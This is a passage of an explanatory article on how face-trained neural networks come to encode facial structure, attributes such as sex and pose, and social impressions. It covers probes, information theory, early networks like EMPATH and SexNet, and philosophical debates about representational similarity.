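# How neural networks trained on faces come to represent facial structure, personal attributes and social impressions

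## What is a hidden layer, and when does it encode something about a face?

A face recognition network is a program that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. Engineers choose a task and a general layout rather than writing the rules themselves, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until errors become rare. This produces internal codes that nobody designed and that hold more information than the task requires. From the numbers for one photograph, researchers can often work out the person's sex or age, the angle of the head, and even how trustworthy strangers would find the face, although the network was given none of this information in training.

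Research on these codes began around 1990 with networks small enough to inspect unit by unit, and it continues in 2026 with methods for analyzing the internal workings of large face recognition models. Computer scientists want to know why the models fail on some faces and what private information their outputs reveal. Psychologists and neuroscientists compare the same models with human face perception.

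### From pixels to an output

A digital photograph is already a list of numbers, one brightness value per colour per pixel. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 of them. A neural network passes these numbers through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function f to the total:

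h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

According to the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons*, the most popular f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older networks mostly used the sigmoid, which converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. The bend in f matters because, if f were a straight line, a stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing.

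A hidden layer is a set of units between the input and the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described hidden units as those whose states the task does not specify. The designer knows what the output should be for a given photograph, but training determines what the hidden units respond to.

Training starts from small random weights. An image goes in, each layer computes its values in turn, and at first the output is wrong. Rumelhart and colleagues measured the error as E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is a unit's actual output, d is its correct output, and the sum runs over all output units and training examples. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the rate at which E would change if that weight grew slightly. This calculation starts at the output and moves backwards layer by layer, hence the name "back-propagation". Each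 weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small constant, and the cycle repeats. Modern face networks use other error measures but train by repeating the same steps.

The smallest demonstration in the 1986 paper, which can be checked by hand, is a network that detects symmetry. Six input units are each on or off, and the output unit should come on only when the pattern is symmetrical about its centre. A single input is no evidence of symmetry, so a weighted sum of the inputs cannot solve the problem. With two hidden units between the inputs and the output, the network learned a solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. In each hidden unit, mirrored inputs had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern summed to zero. The weight sizes for the three mirrored pairs were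 in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other pattern could sum to zero.

A larger network from the same paper is closer to the case of faces. It was trained to complete statements about who is whose father, wife or aunt among 24 people in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't mark nationality or generation. After training, one of the six hidden units that received the people's names mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. These attributes followed regular patterns in the facts the network had to reproduce, so units that encoded them helped lower the error.

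An edge looks much the same wherever it falls in a photograph, so connecting every unit to every pixel is wasteful. A convolutional layer instead applies one small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three, at every position in the image, producing a map of where the grid's pattern occurs. A layer holds many such grids, and the next layer applies its own grids to the resulting maps. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) examined two convolutional networks trained only on identity labels. In one of them, an intermediate layer has 1,024 maps of 14 by 14 values, and a later layer has 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. A pooling step reduces each of those 2,048 maps to a single number, and the final layer outputs 512 numbers, called the embedding, which the network uses to represent the face.

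Training does not require labels. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder computes a hidden code z from the input x, a decoder computes a reconstruction x̂ from z, and training reduces the squared difference between x̂ and x. If z has far fewer numbers than x, the code cannot copy the input and has to summarise it. Some of the first face networks worked this way. A sparse autoencoder may instead have more hidden features than the input has numbers, but only a few can be active at once. Researchers now often fit one to another network's activations, hoping that each feature will isolate one component of those activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number inside the network, from a concept, which is a characteristic that people can describe in words. Researchers have to establish whether a given feature matches a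 concept.

### A face as a point in space

The list of numbers that a layer produces for one image is its activation vector. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. In the same way 512 numbers fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and the geometry carries over. A common measure of how alike two vectors u and v are is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

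A direction in this space is a fixed combination of units, so much of this one, so much of that one, along which activation vectors can differ. A linear probe looks for a direction that tracks some property. It takes the activation vector h and computes

prediction = w · h + b

with weights w and a constant b that the researcher fits afterwards, on images whose property is known. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The probe has weights of its own to learn, and the network under study stays as it was.

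Take four faces and a hidden layer of just two units.

| Face | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sex label | Unit 1 + unit 2 − 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | male | +0.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | male | +0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | female | −0.5 |
| D | 0 | 2 | female | −0.5 |

Unit 1 gives 2 for both face A and face C, which have different labels, so unit 1 alone cannot determine the label. Unit 2 has the same problem with B and D. But the probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −2.5 is positive for both male faces and negative for both female ones. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would find no "sex unit" and might wrongly conclude that the layer did not cleanly encode the label.

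The cosine similarity between faces A and C is about 0.89 despite their different labels, while C and D, which share a label, are at right angles and score 0. Two faces can therefore be close overall and still fall on opposite sides of a probe. In real embeddings, an attribute can also shape the overall layout. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, found structure related to hair colour and image contrast in models trained only on identity labels.

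With four faces and 512 units, as in the toy example, some weighted sum will fit almost any labels, even random ones. A probe's score is therefore informative only on images that weren't used to fit it. Dhar and colleagues, for instance, fitted their probes on 3,000 images and tested them on 2,000 others.

### Structure, attributes and impressions

The properties that researchers look for in these vectors differ in kind, and a probe treats them all alike.

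Facial structure is the physical shape and layout of the face, which a ruler or 3D scanner could measure. Examples are the width of the jaw, the distance between the eyes and the depth of the nose. Most probing work predicts a label, but *Revisiting Marr in Face* (2024) studies structure inside a network with probes that rebuild the face image the way computer graphics does.

An attribute is a describable property of the face or the image, such as age, glasses, pose or smiling. Researchers usually get attributes as tags in a dataset, and the tags can be wrong. CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, has 40 yes-or-no tags per image. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two annotators assign the 40 attributes independently, and the two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12. Their agreement was essentially random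 on high cheekbones, pointed nose and oval face, which all try to describe facial structure with a yes-or-no tag. *MAAD-Face* (2020) checked CelebA's tags against new manual annotations and found them 85% accurate overall. A probe that predicts such a tag has learned to predict what annotators wrote down, including any mistakes that follow a pattern.

A social impression is a judgement that viewers form from a face, for example that the person looks trustworthy or dominant. It describes the viewers' response, so a scanner cannot measure it and inspecting the person pictured cannot confirm it. Datasets mix impressions with other kinds of label. CelebA, for example, lists "Attractive" alongside "Male", "Eyeglasses" and "Smiling", and *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) applies one consistency measure to all of them across photographs of the same person. That makes sense for "Male",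 but two photographs of one person could reasonably get different labels for "Attractive".

### Why no layer can add information

A late layer can't contain more information about sex than the pixels do, even if a probe predicts the sex label better from that layer.

Mutual information, I(x;a), measures how much learning x reduces uncertainty about an attribute a, on average. A label that is male half the time and female half the time carries one bit. In the toy example, unit 1 alone provides half a bit, because a reading of 1 or 0 determines the label and a reading of 2 leaves male and female equally likely. The two units together provide the full bit.

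Now let x be the image and h the activation vector that a trained network computes from it. Anyone who has x can run the network and obtain h, so h cannot reveal anything about a that x did not already contain:

I(h;a) ≤ I(x;a)

This is the data processing inequality. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) applies it to a whole stack of layers, where each layer has at most as much information about the category as the layer before it, and the first has at most as much as the input. The weights contain a great deal of information from the training images, but they are the same for every photograph, so they determine how the network processes a face without adding evidence about that particular face.

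Information does get easier to read in later layers, though. Alain and Bengio illustrated the idea by printing a picture of a lion beside the raw file in hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person quickly recognize the lion. They also put probes into ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into object classes. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the test images wrong, and one on the last block of layers got 31% wrong, with the error falling almost steadily in between.

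Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Fix a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear ones. Let H_V(a|x) be the lowest average prediction error that any member of V achieves when given x (they use the logarithmic loss), and H_V(a) the lowest error without x. The usable information is the difference:

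I_V(x→a) = H_V(a) − H_V(a|x)

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is limited, computation can increase the quantity. The paper's example is an encrypted message. The ciphertext determines the plain text, so the two contain the same information about the message's subject, but a reader who cannot break the code can get almost none of it until the message is decrypted.

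When researchers report that a hidden layer "comes to encode" the sex label, they can only mean that the layers have kept information already in the picture and put it into a form that a simple predictor can use. Some of this happens without any learning. In a small digit-reading network with random, untrained weights, Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 8% to 2% as they moved up the layers. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training until someone has run the same probe on the untrained network.

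Dhar and colleagues found this apparent paradox in a network trained on faces. When a linear predictor estimated yaw, the left-right turn of the head, its error fell from 11.42 degrees at one intermediate layer to 8.64 at a later one, then rose to 11.65 at the embedding. Much as Alain and Bengio would, they attributed the fall to yaw becoming easier to predict from the representation. Part of the difference may also come from sampling, because at the intermediate layers they gave the predictor only a random sample of the feature maps, 11 of 1,024 at the first and 42 of 2,048 at the second. The yaw values they used were another network's estimates.

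### Present, readable, used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, clarifies what people mean when they say that an internal state represents something. Three of its distinctions are the most relevant to faces.

Information about an attribute is *present* in a layer if the activation vectors depend statistically on that attribute at all. This condition is easy to meet: even the raw signal from the retina and the pixels of a photograph contain information about the identity of the object in view.

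Information in a layer is *linearly readable* if a weighted sum of the units' outputs can extract it. In a modified version of the toy example, the male faces give (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the female faces give (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two units together still determine the label, but no weighted sum can extract it, because the male and female points have the same average and no straight line can separate them. One more hidden layer could separate them. Researchers favour the linear test because a unit in the next layer also begins with a weighted sum, so it can extract whatever a linear probe can. Baker and colleagues point out that the test rests on an assumption about the system reading the information, and that for real brains it may be too strict in some respects and too loose in others.

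Information is *used* if it affects what the network does next. No probe can establish this, however accurate. *Beyond Identity* (2020) reports that hair colour, beards and accessories can be predicted with high accuracy from face embeddings, but this doesn't show whether any of them affects which photographs the network matches. Two reviews of work on the insides of neural networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), make the same distinction between information that can be decoded and information that enters the computation. The usual test is an intervention, in which researchers change or remove the information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Some researchers have since done this with face models.

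Probes can miss information that a network uses and recover information that it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects, using both probes and patching, which overwrites part of the network's activations during a run. In the middle layers, patching the activations that correspond to the objects changed the network's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations that correspond to the objects, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

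## What did the hidden units of the first face networks learn?

Around 1990, several groups trained small networks on collections of face photographs that would now count as tiny, then tested the hidden code on other tasks. Cottrell and Metcalfe (1990), in *EMPATH*, trained an autoencoder only to reproduce 160 photographs. They then used its hidden layer to identify each person, their sex and the emotion they were acting out.

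### Forty numbers for a face

The photographs showed 20 introductory psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, ten women and ten men. Each posed for eight pictures, feigning a different state in each: astonished, delighted, pleased, relaxed, sleepy, bored, miserable and angry. The list follows a circle that the psychologist James Russell had derived from people's ratings of how similar emotion words are. Its axes run from displeasure to pleasure and from low to high arousal. Neighbouring states on the circle should therefore look alike, including angry and astonished, the last and first on the list. The students acted astonished and delighted with enthusiasm, but their miserable, bored and sleepy faces were not very clear.

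Cottrell and Metcalfe aligned the pictures on the eyes and mouth, so that a given pixel fell on roughly the same part of every face. They reduced each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and gave them all the same brightness and variance, so that a classifier could not rely on overall lightness. The autoencoder had 4,096 inputs, 40 hidden units and 4,096 outputs, so it compressed each picture into about a hundredth as many numbers. Every hidden unit received input from every pixel. After training, the reproductions differed from the originals by about 12 grey levels per pixel.

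Cottrell and Metcalfe then fed the 40 hidden activations to small classifiers. For identity and sex, they used a single layer with one output for each name and one for sex, which is essentially a set of linear probes. The classifier named the right person in 99% of the photographs, with one mistake, in which it confused one woman with another. It got the sex right every time. A classifier with a hidden layer did worse on both tasks, so identity and sex could already be read linearly from the 40 activations, at least for these photographs.

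All of those scores were measured on the photographs used for training, and the perfect score for sex is weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier that had in effect memorised the 20 students shown in the 160 photographs would have scored as well as one that had found something common to the men. If the eight pictures of each person lie close together in the hidden space, the classifier only has to divide about 20 clusters into two groups. With 40 numbers to weigh, it could almost certainly have divided them by an arbitrary trait too, such as the first letter of their surnames.

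Emotion was harder to classify. A classifier with 20 hidden units did better than a single layer, which suggests that the 40 numbers did not encode the eight emotions in such a simple form. The classifier learned the positive emotions first, and longer training improved some categories at the expense of others. Cottrell and Metcalfe also tested emotion on 40 photographs of five people whom neither the autoencoder nor the classifier had seen. They called the results "not spectacular". More training made the results worse, a sign that the classifier was adapting to peculiarities of the 20 students. It did best on the new people's positive expressions.

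To provide a comparison with the networks, ten volunteers looked at 40 of the training photographs and judged whether each face was a good example of each of the eight adjectives. They accepted "delighted" for a pleased face in 45 of 50 cases. Their answers fell into a positive group (astonished, delighted, pleased) and a negative group. "Relaxed" fell between the two and suited almost any face to some degree. Angry and astonished faces did not blend into each other, although Russell's circle puts them side by side.

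Ten versions of the emotion classifier showed some of the same grouping. They also accepted "angry" as a label for delighted and pleased faces, which people rarely did. This may be partly an artefact, because Cottrell and Metcalfe had lowered the threshold for a "yes" until the networks' rate of "yes" responses roughly matched the volunteers'. The sample was too small and variable for a statistical test, so the comparison is only a rough guide to where the networks and the people agreed.

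Cottrell later returned to the question with a network trained directly to recognise six basic emotions, described by Dailey, Cottrell and colleagues (2002) in a second paper called *EMPATH* ("EMotion PATtern recognition using Holons"). They compared the network with people who had labelled photographs blended in steps from one expression to another. People's labels switched abruptly partway through a blend, as if expressions were separate categories. But people also answered more slowly near the switch, and could often tell which second emotion was mixed in at 30%, as if expressions formed a continuum. The model's outputs, averaged over 13 networks, correlated at 0.94 with people's choices of label. The model also reproduced the evidence for both views, which shows that a network whose internal code varies smoothly can produce sharp labels.

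### Where the face-like features came from

A hidden unit's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it, together with the weights it gives to the pixels there. In EMPATH each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights form a 64 by 64 picture. Cottrell and Metcalfe found white noise in these pictures. They also published 16 face-like pictures as the network's "holons", but these came from a further analysis of the activations and do not show the weights of single units.

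They began by running all 160 photographs through the network and recording the 40 activations for each. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. It starts from the covariance matrix, a 40 by 40 table that records how each pair of hidden units varies together:

C = (1/n) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

Here h is the activation vector for one photograph, h̄ is the average over all n photographs, and the sum runs over the photographs. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which

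Cv = λv

where the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along v. The component with the largest λ is the direction in which the photographs differ most. The next is the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to it, and so on. A component is still a list of 40 numbers, so Cottrell and Metcalfe passed each one through the decoder half of the network, which turned it into a picture. These pictures looked like blurred whole faces.

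A case with two hidden units shows how noise-like units can hide orderly features. Suppose faces differ in two independent ways, a and b, with variance 4 along a and variance 1 along b, and suppose training has produced the units

h₁ = 0.6a − 0.8b and h₂ = 0.8a + 0.6b.

Each unit mixes a and b, so neither unit looks like either one. The units' variances are 2.08 and 2.92, and their covariance is 1.44. Their covariance matrix has eigenvectors (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 4, and (−0.8, 0.6), with eigenvalue 1. Weighting the units by these eigenvectors undoes the mixing, since 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ = a and −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ = b.

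Training has no reason to avoid such mixing. If U is a matrix whose columns are the 40 main components of the photographs themselves, the best possible linear compression to 40 numbers reproduces a picture x (measured from the average picture) as UUᵀx. An autoencoder could reach this result with hidden units equal to Uᵀx, one unit per component. It could equally use the hidden code AUᵀx, where A is any mixing of the 40 numbers that can be undone, and let the decoder undo it:

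UA⁻¹ · AUᵀx = UUᵀx

Cottrell and Paul Munro found in 1988 that the hidden units of such compression networks span roughly the same space as the main principal components of the images. Different mixtures of these components can span the same space, and they then give the same reconstruction and the same error. Back-propagation only lowers the error, so the random starting weights largely determine which mixture the network learns.

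The noise in EMPATH's weights probably has another source. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training pictures, so 160 pictures can change the weights in at most 160 of their 4,096 dimensions. In the other dimensions the weights keep their random starting values, because EMPATH did not use weight decay, a common addition to training that would have shrunk them. This leftover randomness is visible when the weights are displayed as a picture, but it does not affect the network's response to any training photograph. Looking at the weights alone can therefore mislead, because much of what they contain may relate to patterns that never occur in a face.

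The holons resembled eigenfaces, the pictures that Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland were producing at about the same time by applying principal component analysis directly to the pixels of face photographs. Adding the right amount of each eigenface to an average face approximates any face in the set, with the smallest possible squared error for the number of eigenfaces used. The resemblance follows from the mathematics in the previous paragraphs. If A is a pure rotation, the component analysis of the hidden layer recovers the eigenfaces exactly. If A also stretches some directions more than others, it recovers blends of them, and the bend in the sigmoid adds further distortion. EMPATH's holons therefore mostly summarize how the 160 photographs varied, and are not evidence that the network had discovered categories such as "male" or "smiling".

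Cottrell and Metcalfe defined a holon as a unit whose receptive field covers the whole object it represents, so the noise-like units are holons too. They preferred codes in which every unit carries an equal share of the information, because such codes withstand noise and have no "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to one particular person. They had in mind the cells that respond to faces in the monkey brain's superior temporal sulcus, which a whole-face code could explain without assigning one cell to each acquaintance. They admitted a weakness in the definition, that nobody can say precisely what counts as a whole object. Meeting the definition also proves little in EMPATH's case, since the designers had connected every hidden unit to every pixel.

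A whole-face code turned out to be an imperfect model of how people recognise faces. In *When Holistic Processing is Not Enough*, Zhang and Cottrell tested the later expression model on versions of one woman's face with altered eyes or mouth, spacing between features, or outline. The model was "overly holistic" in that it detected changes in spacing most easily. According to the study's title, local features helped. Researchers are still looking for a model that correctly balances whole-face and local information. In *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) attribute holistic processing to the way a network's code for one part of a face takes in information from the rest. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and lets the code for each patch draw on the others, so whole-face effects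 need not come from units that each cover the whole face.

### SexNet, with and without the hidden layer

EMPATH could not show whether a hidden code helps to determine the sex of someone new. In *SexNet*, Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski studied sex classification alone, using 90 faces. They thought it was a good test because people can easily tell the sex of a face but cannot say how. Beards, makeup and hairstyles help, but people can manage without them, and even when these cues suggest the other sex. They wrote that the task seemed to follow no simple algorithm.

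SexNet's design resembled EMPATH's. An autoencoder with 900 inputs, 40 hidden units and 900 outputs compressed pictures of 30 by 30 pixels. A second network, SexNet proper, took the 40 hidden activations and learned to output 1 for a male face and 0 for a female one. Its average error was 8.1%, against 11.6% for people who judged the same faces. The difference is about three of the 90 faces, so the result supports the claim that the network did about as well as people, but not that it did better. People also misjudged some of the faces that the network got wrong.

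The comparison with people doesn't show what the 40 hidden units contributed, because a computer might have been able to judge sex directly from the pixels. Michael Gray and the three researchers who built SexNet tested this in *A Perceptron Reveals the Face of Sex* (Gray, Lawrence and colleagues, 1995). They used a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, which has no hidden layer. It takes one weighted sum of the pixels and classifies the face as male if the total exceeds a threshold.

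A perceptron, which classifies a face from a single weighted sum of its brightness values, is a baseline for testing whether SexNet's hidden layer helps. If the perceptron judges new faces as accurately as SexNet does, the task does not need hidden features. Only if SexNet were more accurate would there be a sign that compression helps. The perceptron is also easier to inspect because it has one weight for each pixel, so its weights show directly which regions of the face favour an answer of male or female.

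Compression could help a classifier by narrowing the choice of solutions, even though it cannot add information about the face (the data processing inequality). At SexNet's resolution, a perceptron has 900 weights and at most 90 faces to learn from, so many settings of the weights fit the training faces perfectly, and most of them depend on chance features of those faces. After compression, a linear classifier has only 40 weights, and the 40 numbers it receives describe ways in which many faces differ. SexNet's nonlinear units could also help by letting it draw a boundary that no weighted sum of pixels can draw.

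### Sex in the large components, identity in the small ones

Alice O'Toole, Hervé Abdi, Dominique Valentin and their colleagues removed the hidden units altogether and could then say exactly which features their network had learned. They used a linear autoassociator, a network in which every pixel connects to every other pixel. In its simplest version the strength of each connection is the product of the two pixel values, summed over all the faces learned, so pixels that tend to be bright together become strongly connected. With each face written as a column of pixel values x, the table of connections is

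W = Σ xxᵀ

One tests the memory by multiplying a face by W and comparing the result with the original. The more similar the two are, the more familiar the face is to the network.

This matrix has eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the network's response to a face can be written in terms of them:

Wx = λ₁(u₁ · x)u₁ + λ₂(u₂ · x)u₂ + …

The network in effect measures how much of each eigenvector the face contains and adds the eigenvectors back in those amounts, giving more weight to those with large eigenvalues. The eigenvectors play the same role as hidden units in an autoencoder. They closely resemble eigenfaces. The main difference is that the average face is not subtracted beforehand, so the first eigenvector mostly captures what all faces have in common.

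O'Toole and her colleagues then asked which eigenvectors were useful for which task. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues worked best for classifying faces by sex. In one set of photographs, the second, the third and one other near the top of the ranking carried most of the information about sex. The top eigenvectors were poor for telling learned faces from new ones, and those with smaller eigenvalues were better. A small set of the largest components summarises a face with the least squared error, but it leaves out much of what makes the face recognisable.

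Differences between typical male and typical female photographs, in the brow, the jaw or the hair, recur across the whole set and change many pixels in a consistent way, so they account for a lot of the variance, while a detail peculiar to one person accounts for very little. The large components also describe new faces about as well as old ones, so they cannot be used to tell the two apart.

EMPATH's 99% accuracy on identity, from 40 units that span the larger components, does not contradict this because the tasks differ. EMPATH's classifier only had to tell 20 known people apart, using 40 numbers. The autoassociator had to determine whether it had seen a face before, and a stranger's resemblance to the average of many faces does not help with that.

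Valentin and her colleagues then measured how closely the eigenvectors from a small sample of faces match those from a large one. They drew samples of various sizes, half male and half female, trained an autoassociator on each, and correlated its eigenvectors with those from the full set. Two faces were usually enough to approximate the first eigenvector well. The next few needed more faces but were still fairly stable. Those with small eigenvalues changed greatly from sample to sample, because they described the particular people in each sample. Codes for an attribute such as sex can therefore carry over from one group of faces to another in a way that codes for individuals cannot.

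What a network learns about sex from one group of faces carries over only partly to another. When the researchers trained one autoassociator on Caucasian faces and another on Japanese faces, each classified the sex of new faces more accurately for its own group, but stayed above chance on the other. Japanese faces were easier to classify overall, and the photographs suggest that hair length was the reason. All the Japanese men in the set had very short hair and most of the Japanese women had medium-length or long hair, while hair length overlapped between the Caucasian men and women. In an earlier experiment, people had done better on the Caucasian faces, but those pictures had been cropped to remove the hair. Hair length was one of the large, consistent differences between the Japanese photographs, so the large components captured it, and it happened to correlate with sex.

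The group also saw a parallel with prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces that can follow brain damage. Some patients cannot identify a face or even tell whether it is familiar, but can still judge its sex and approximate age. If random damage to an autoassociator destroys the fragile small components first, it should produce the same pattern. The researchers knew of no patients with the opposite pattern, which fitted the idea. They limited the analogy to patients with perceptual problems, because recognition can also fail at later stages. They described an extension to unconscious recognition as speculative.

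In all of these networks, the hidden units encoded what varied most across a set of photographs. Sex was easy to read from them because it changed many pixels at once, even though the networks were not trained to tell people apart. In less carefully matched photographs, lighting or the angle of the head would be encoded for the same reason. Training a network to identify people instead favours differences that help distinguish one person from another.

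### Are positions in the hidden space concepts?

The philosopher Paul Churchland drew a theory of the mind from networks like these, and he often used Cottrell's face networks as an example. Training divides the hidden activation space into regions, such as one for male faces and another for female faces. At the centre of each region is a typical case, or prototype. In Churchland's view, applying a concept means having an activation vector close to its prototype, and two concepts are similar in meaning if they are close together in the space. In *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's 1989 book *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, McCauley notes that much of the book depends on this prototype model, including its treatment of explanation, theories and conceptual change.

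Churchland held this idea for decades. According to *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese study of his view of scientific theories, his 2012 book treats the activation space of a face network as a conceptual framework for human faces. He sees a scientific theory as the same sort of thing, an activation space shaped by learning. In his view, to understand an event is to activate a suitable prototype, as when someone sees what looks like a bit of string sticking out of a bush and realises that it is a mouse's tail.

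Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the theory could not explain how two people ever share a concept. Churchland's rule compares positions within one space, but each person has a different hidden space, so we must first know when two spaces count as the same. Fodor and Lepore argued that the spaces need at least the same dimensions, and that those dimensions must have the same meanings, since positions are supposed to fix meanings. But sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. The same problem arises for networks, because two networks trained on the same faces from different random starting weights may have different numbers of hidden units and no units that correspond.

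Cottrell and the philosopher Aarre Laakso replied in a conference paper, *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998), and then in a fuller version in 2000. They accepted that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to others in the same space, but argued that one can compare those relations across two spaces by comparing distances, without matching the spaces' dimensions. They gave both networks the same m items and, within each network, measured the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of items. This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and the correlation between the lists measures how similar the two spaces are.

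A network with two hidden units might represent three faces as (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), while a network with three hidden units represents them as (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 1). The distances between the faces are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second, so the two lists correlate perfectly even though the units have nothing obvious in common. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space does not change this correlation. The measure therefore suits EMPATH, in which the individual units were an arbitrary mixture and only the arrangement of the faces was informative.

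Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on colours rather than faces. They trained networks with three hidden units to sort 627 light measurements into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they wrote the same measurements in four formats and trained five networks on each. Three formats encoded the measured light as decimals, binary digits or overlapping bumps of activity. The fourth gave only each sample's serial number.

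The distances between hidden-unit activations correlated above 0.87 among networks trained on the same format, and above 0.8 between networks trained on different formats of the light measurements. The similarity across formats is less surprising because distances in two of those formats were almost perfectly correlated before training, and distances in the binary format correlated with both at about 0.6. Serial numbers are a better test because their distances were almost unrelated to those of the other formats, yet after training the hidden distances correlated with the others only somewhat less strongly. However, the samples were numbered in order of colour, so the serial numbers did contain information about the answer. In further experiments, Laakso and Cottrell also varied the number of hidden units and again found similar arrangements.

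The networks probably agreed largely because they had all learned to produce the same five labels. Any network that succeeds at this task is likely to group the reds together and keep them away from the blues, and the distances between groups then dominate the correlation. The experiment shows that networks with different units can share an arrangement, and that we can measure how similar their arrangements are. Fodor and Lepore had denied that this was possible, so the reply succeeds on that point.

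Churchland adopted the measure in 1998 and declared the challenge answered. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore reply that he missed the point, because even a perfectly good measure of similar meaning could not replace the notion of the same meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, for example, but it does not make the sentence "Nixon is dead" true. Someone who wants a diamond may not want a convincing imitation, even though it is designed to be similar. The meaning of a sentence also depends on the meanings of its words, and sentences built from words with similar meanings do not reliably have similar meanings themselves. Their general objection is that identical things are identical in every way, whereas similar things are similar in some respect, and the respect in which they are similar can matter.

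Another objection is that people who share a concept can know different things about it. Two people may both have the concept of a dog, though one grew up with dogs and the other has only read about them. Their different histories would put "dog" in different positions relative to their other concepts. Fodor and Lepore call this the problem of collateral information. A theory of meaning has to separate differences in the concept itself from differences in what people have learned about dogs. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's measure does not meet this objection. A correlation between distances combines both kinds of difference in one number.

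The Japanese photographs illustrate why it matters in practice to specify in what respect two codes are similar. One network might separate those faces by hair length and another by jaw shape. Short hair and male jaws went together in that set, so the two networks could place the faces at nearly the same distances apart, and Laakso and Cottrell's measure would rate the networks as highly similar. But they would respond quite differently to a woman with short hair.

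Neuroscientists met the same problem when they began to compare models with brains, since no unit in a model corresponds to any particular recording site. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a method that became widely used. Like Laakso and Cottrell's, it compares relations among the responses to a shared set of stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues have since argued that researchers draw wrong conclusions about mechanism from it, and that this could explain contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble the primate visual system. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing methods and no settled account of what it means for two systems to be alike. For the two imaginary face networks, a better test would use new photographs in which hair length and jaw shape no longer go together.

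## Do successive layers build a face out of edges and parts?

The face networks of the early 1990s compressed a photograph in a single step. Later networks pass it through many layers. Introductions to the subject often say that the first layers detect edges, the middle ones combine edges into eyes and noses, and the last ones combine these parts into faces.

This account claims that simple features come before complicated ones, that the middle layers contain recognisable parts of faces, that the last layers respond to how those parts are arranged, and that the network learns all this from examples. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

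### The network behind the familiar pictures

*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) contains the classic illustrations of edges, parts and faces. The network, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, learned from unlabeled photographs. Each machine has a layer of inputs v and a layer of hidden units h that are either on or off. An image determines how likely each hidden unit is to switch on, P(h = 1) = σ(Wv + b), where σ is the sigmoid, W the weights and b the biases. The hidden units in turn determine a probable image through the same weights.

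One training step goes up, down and up again. A photograph sets the hidden units, the hidden units generate a reconstruction, and the reconstruction sets the hidden units a second time. Each weight then changes according to how often its input and its hidden unit are active together:

ΔW ∝ (v × h for the photograph) − (v × h for the reconstruction)

This makes the network more likely to generate images like the photograph. The layers are convolutional. A pooling step replaces each block of neighbouring positions with a single value, which is on if the filter's pattern occurred anywhere in the block.

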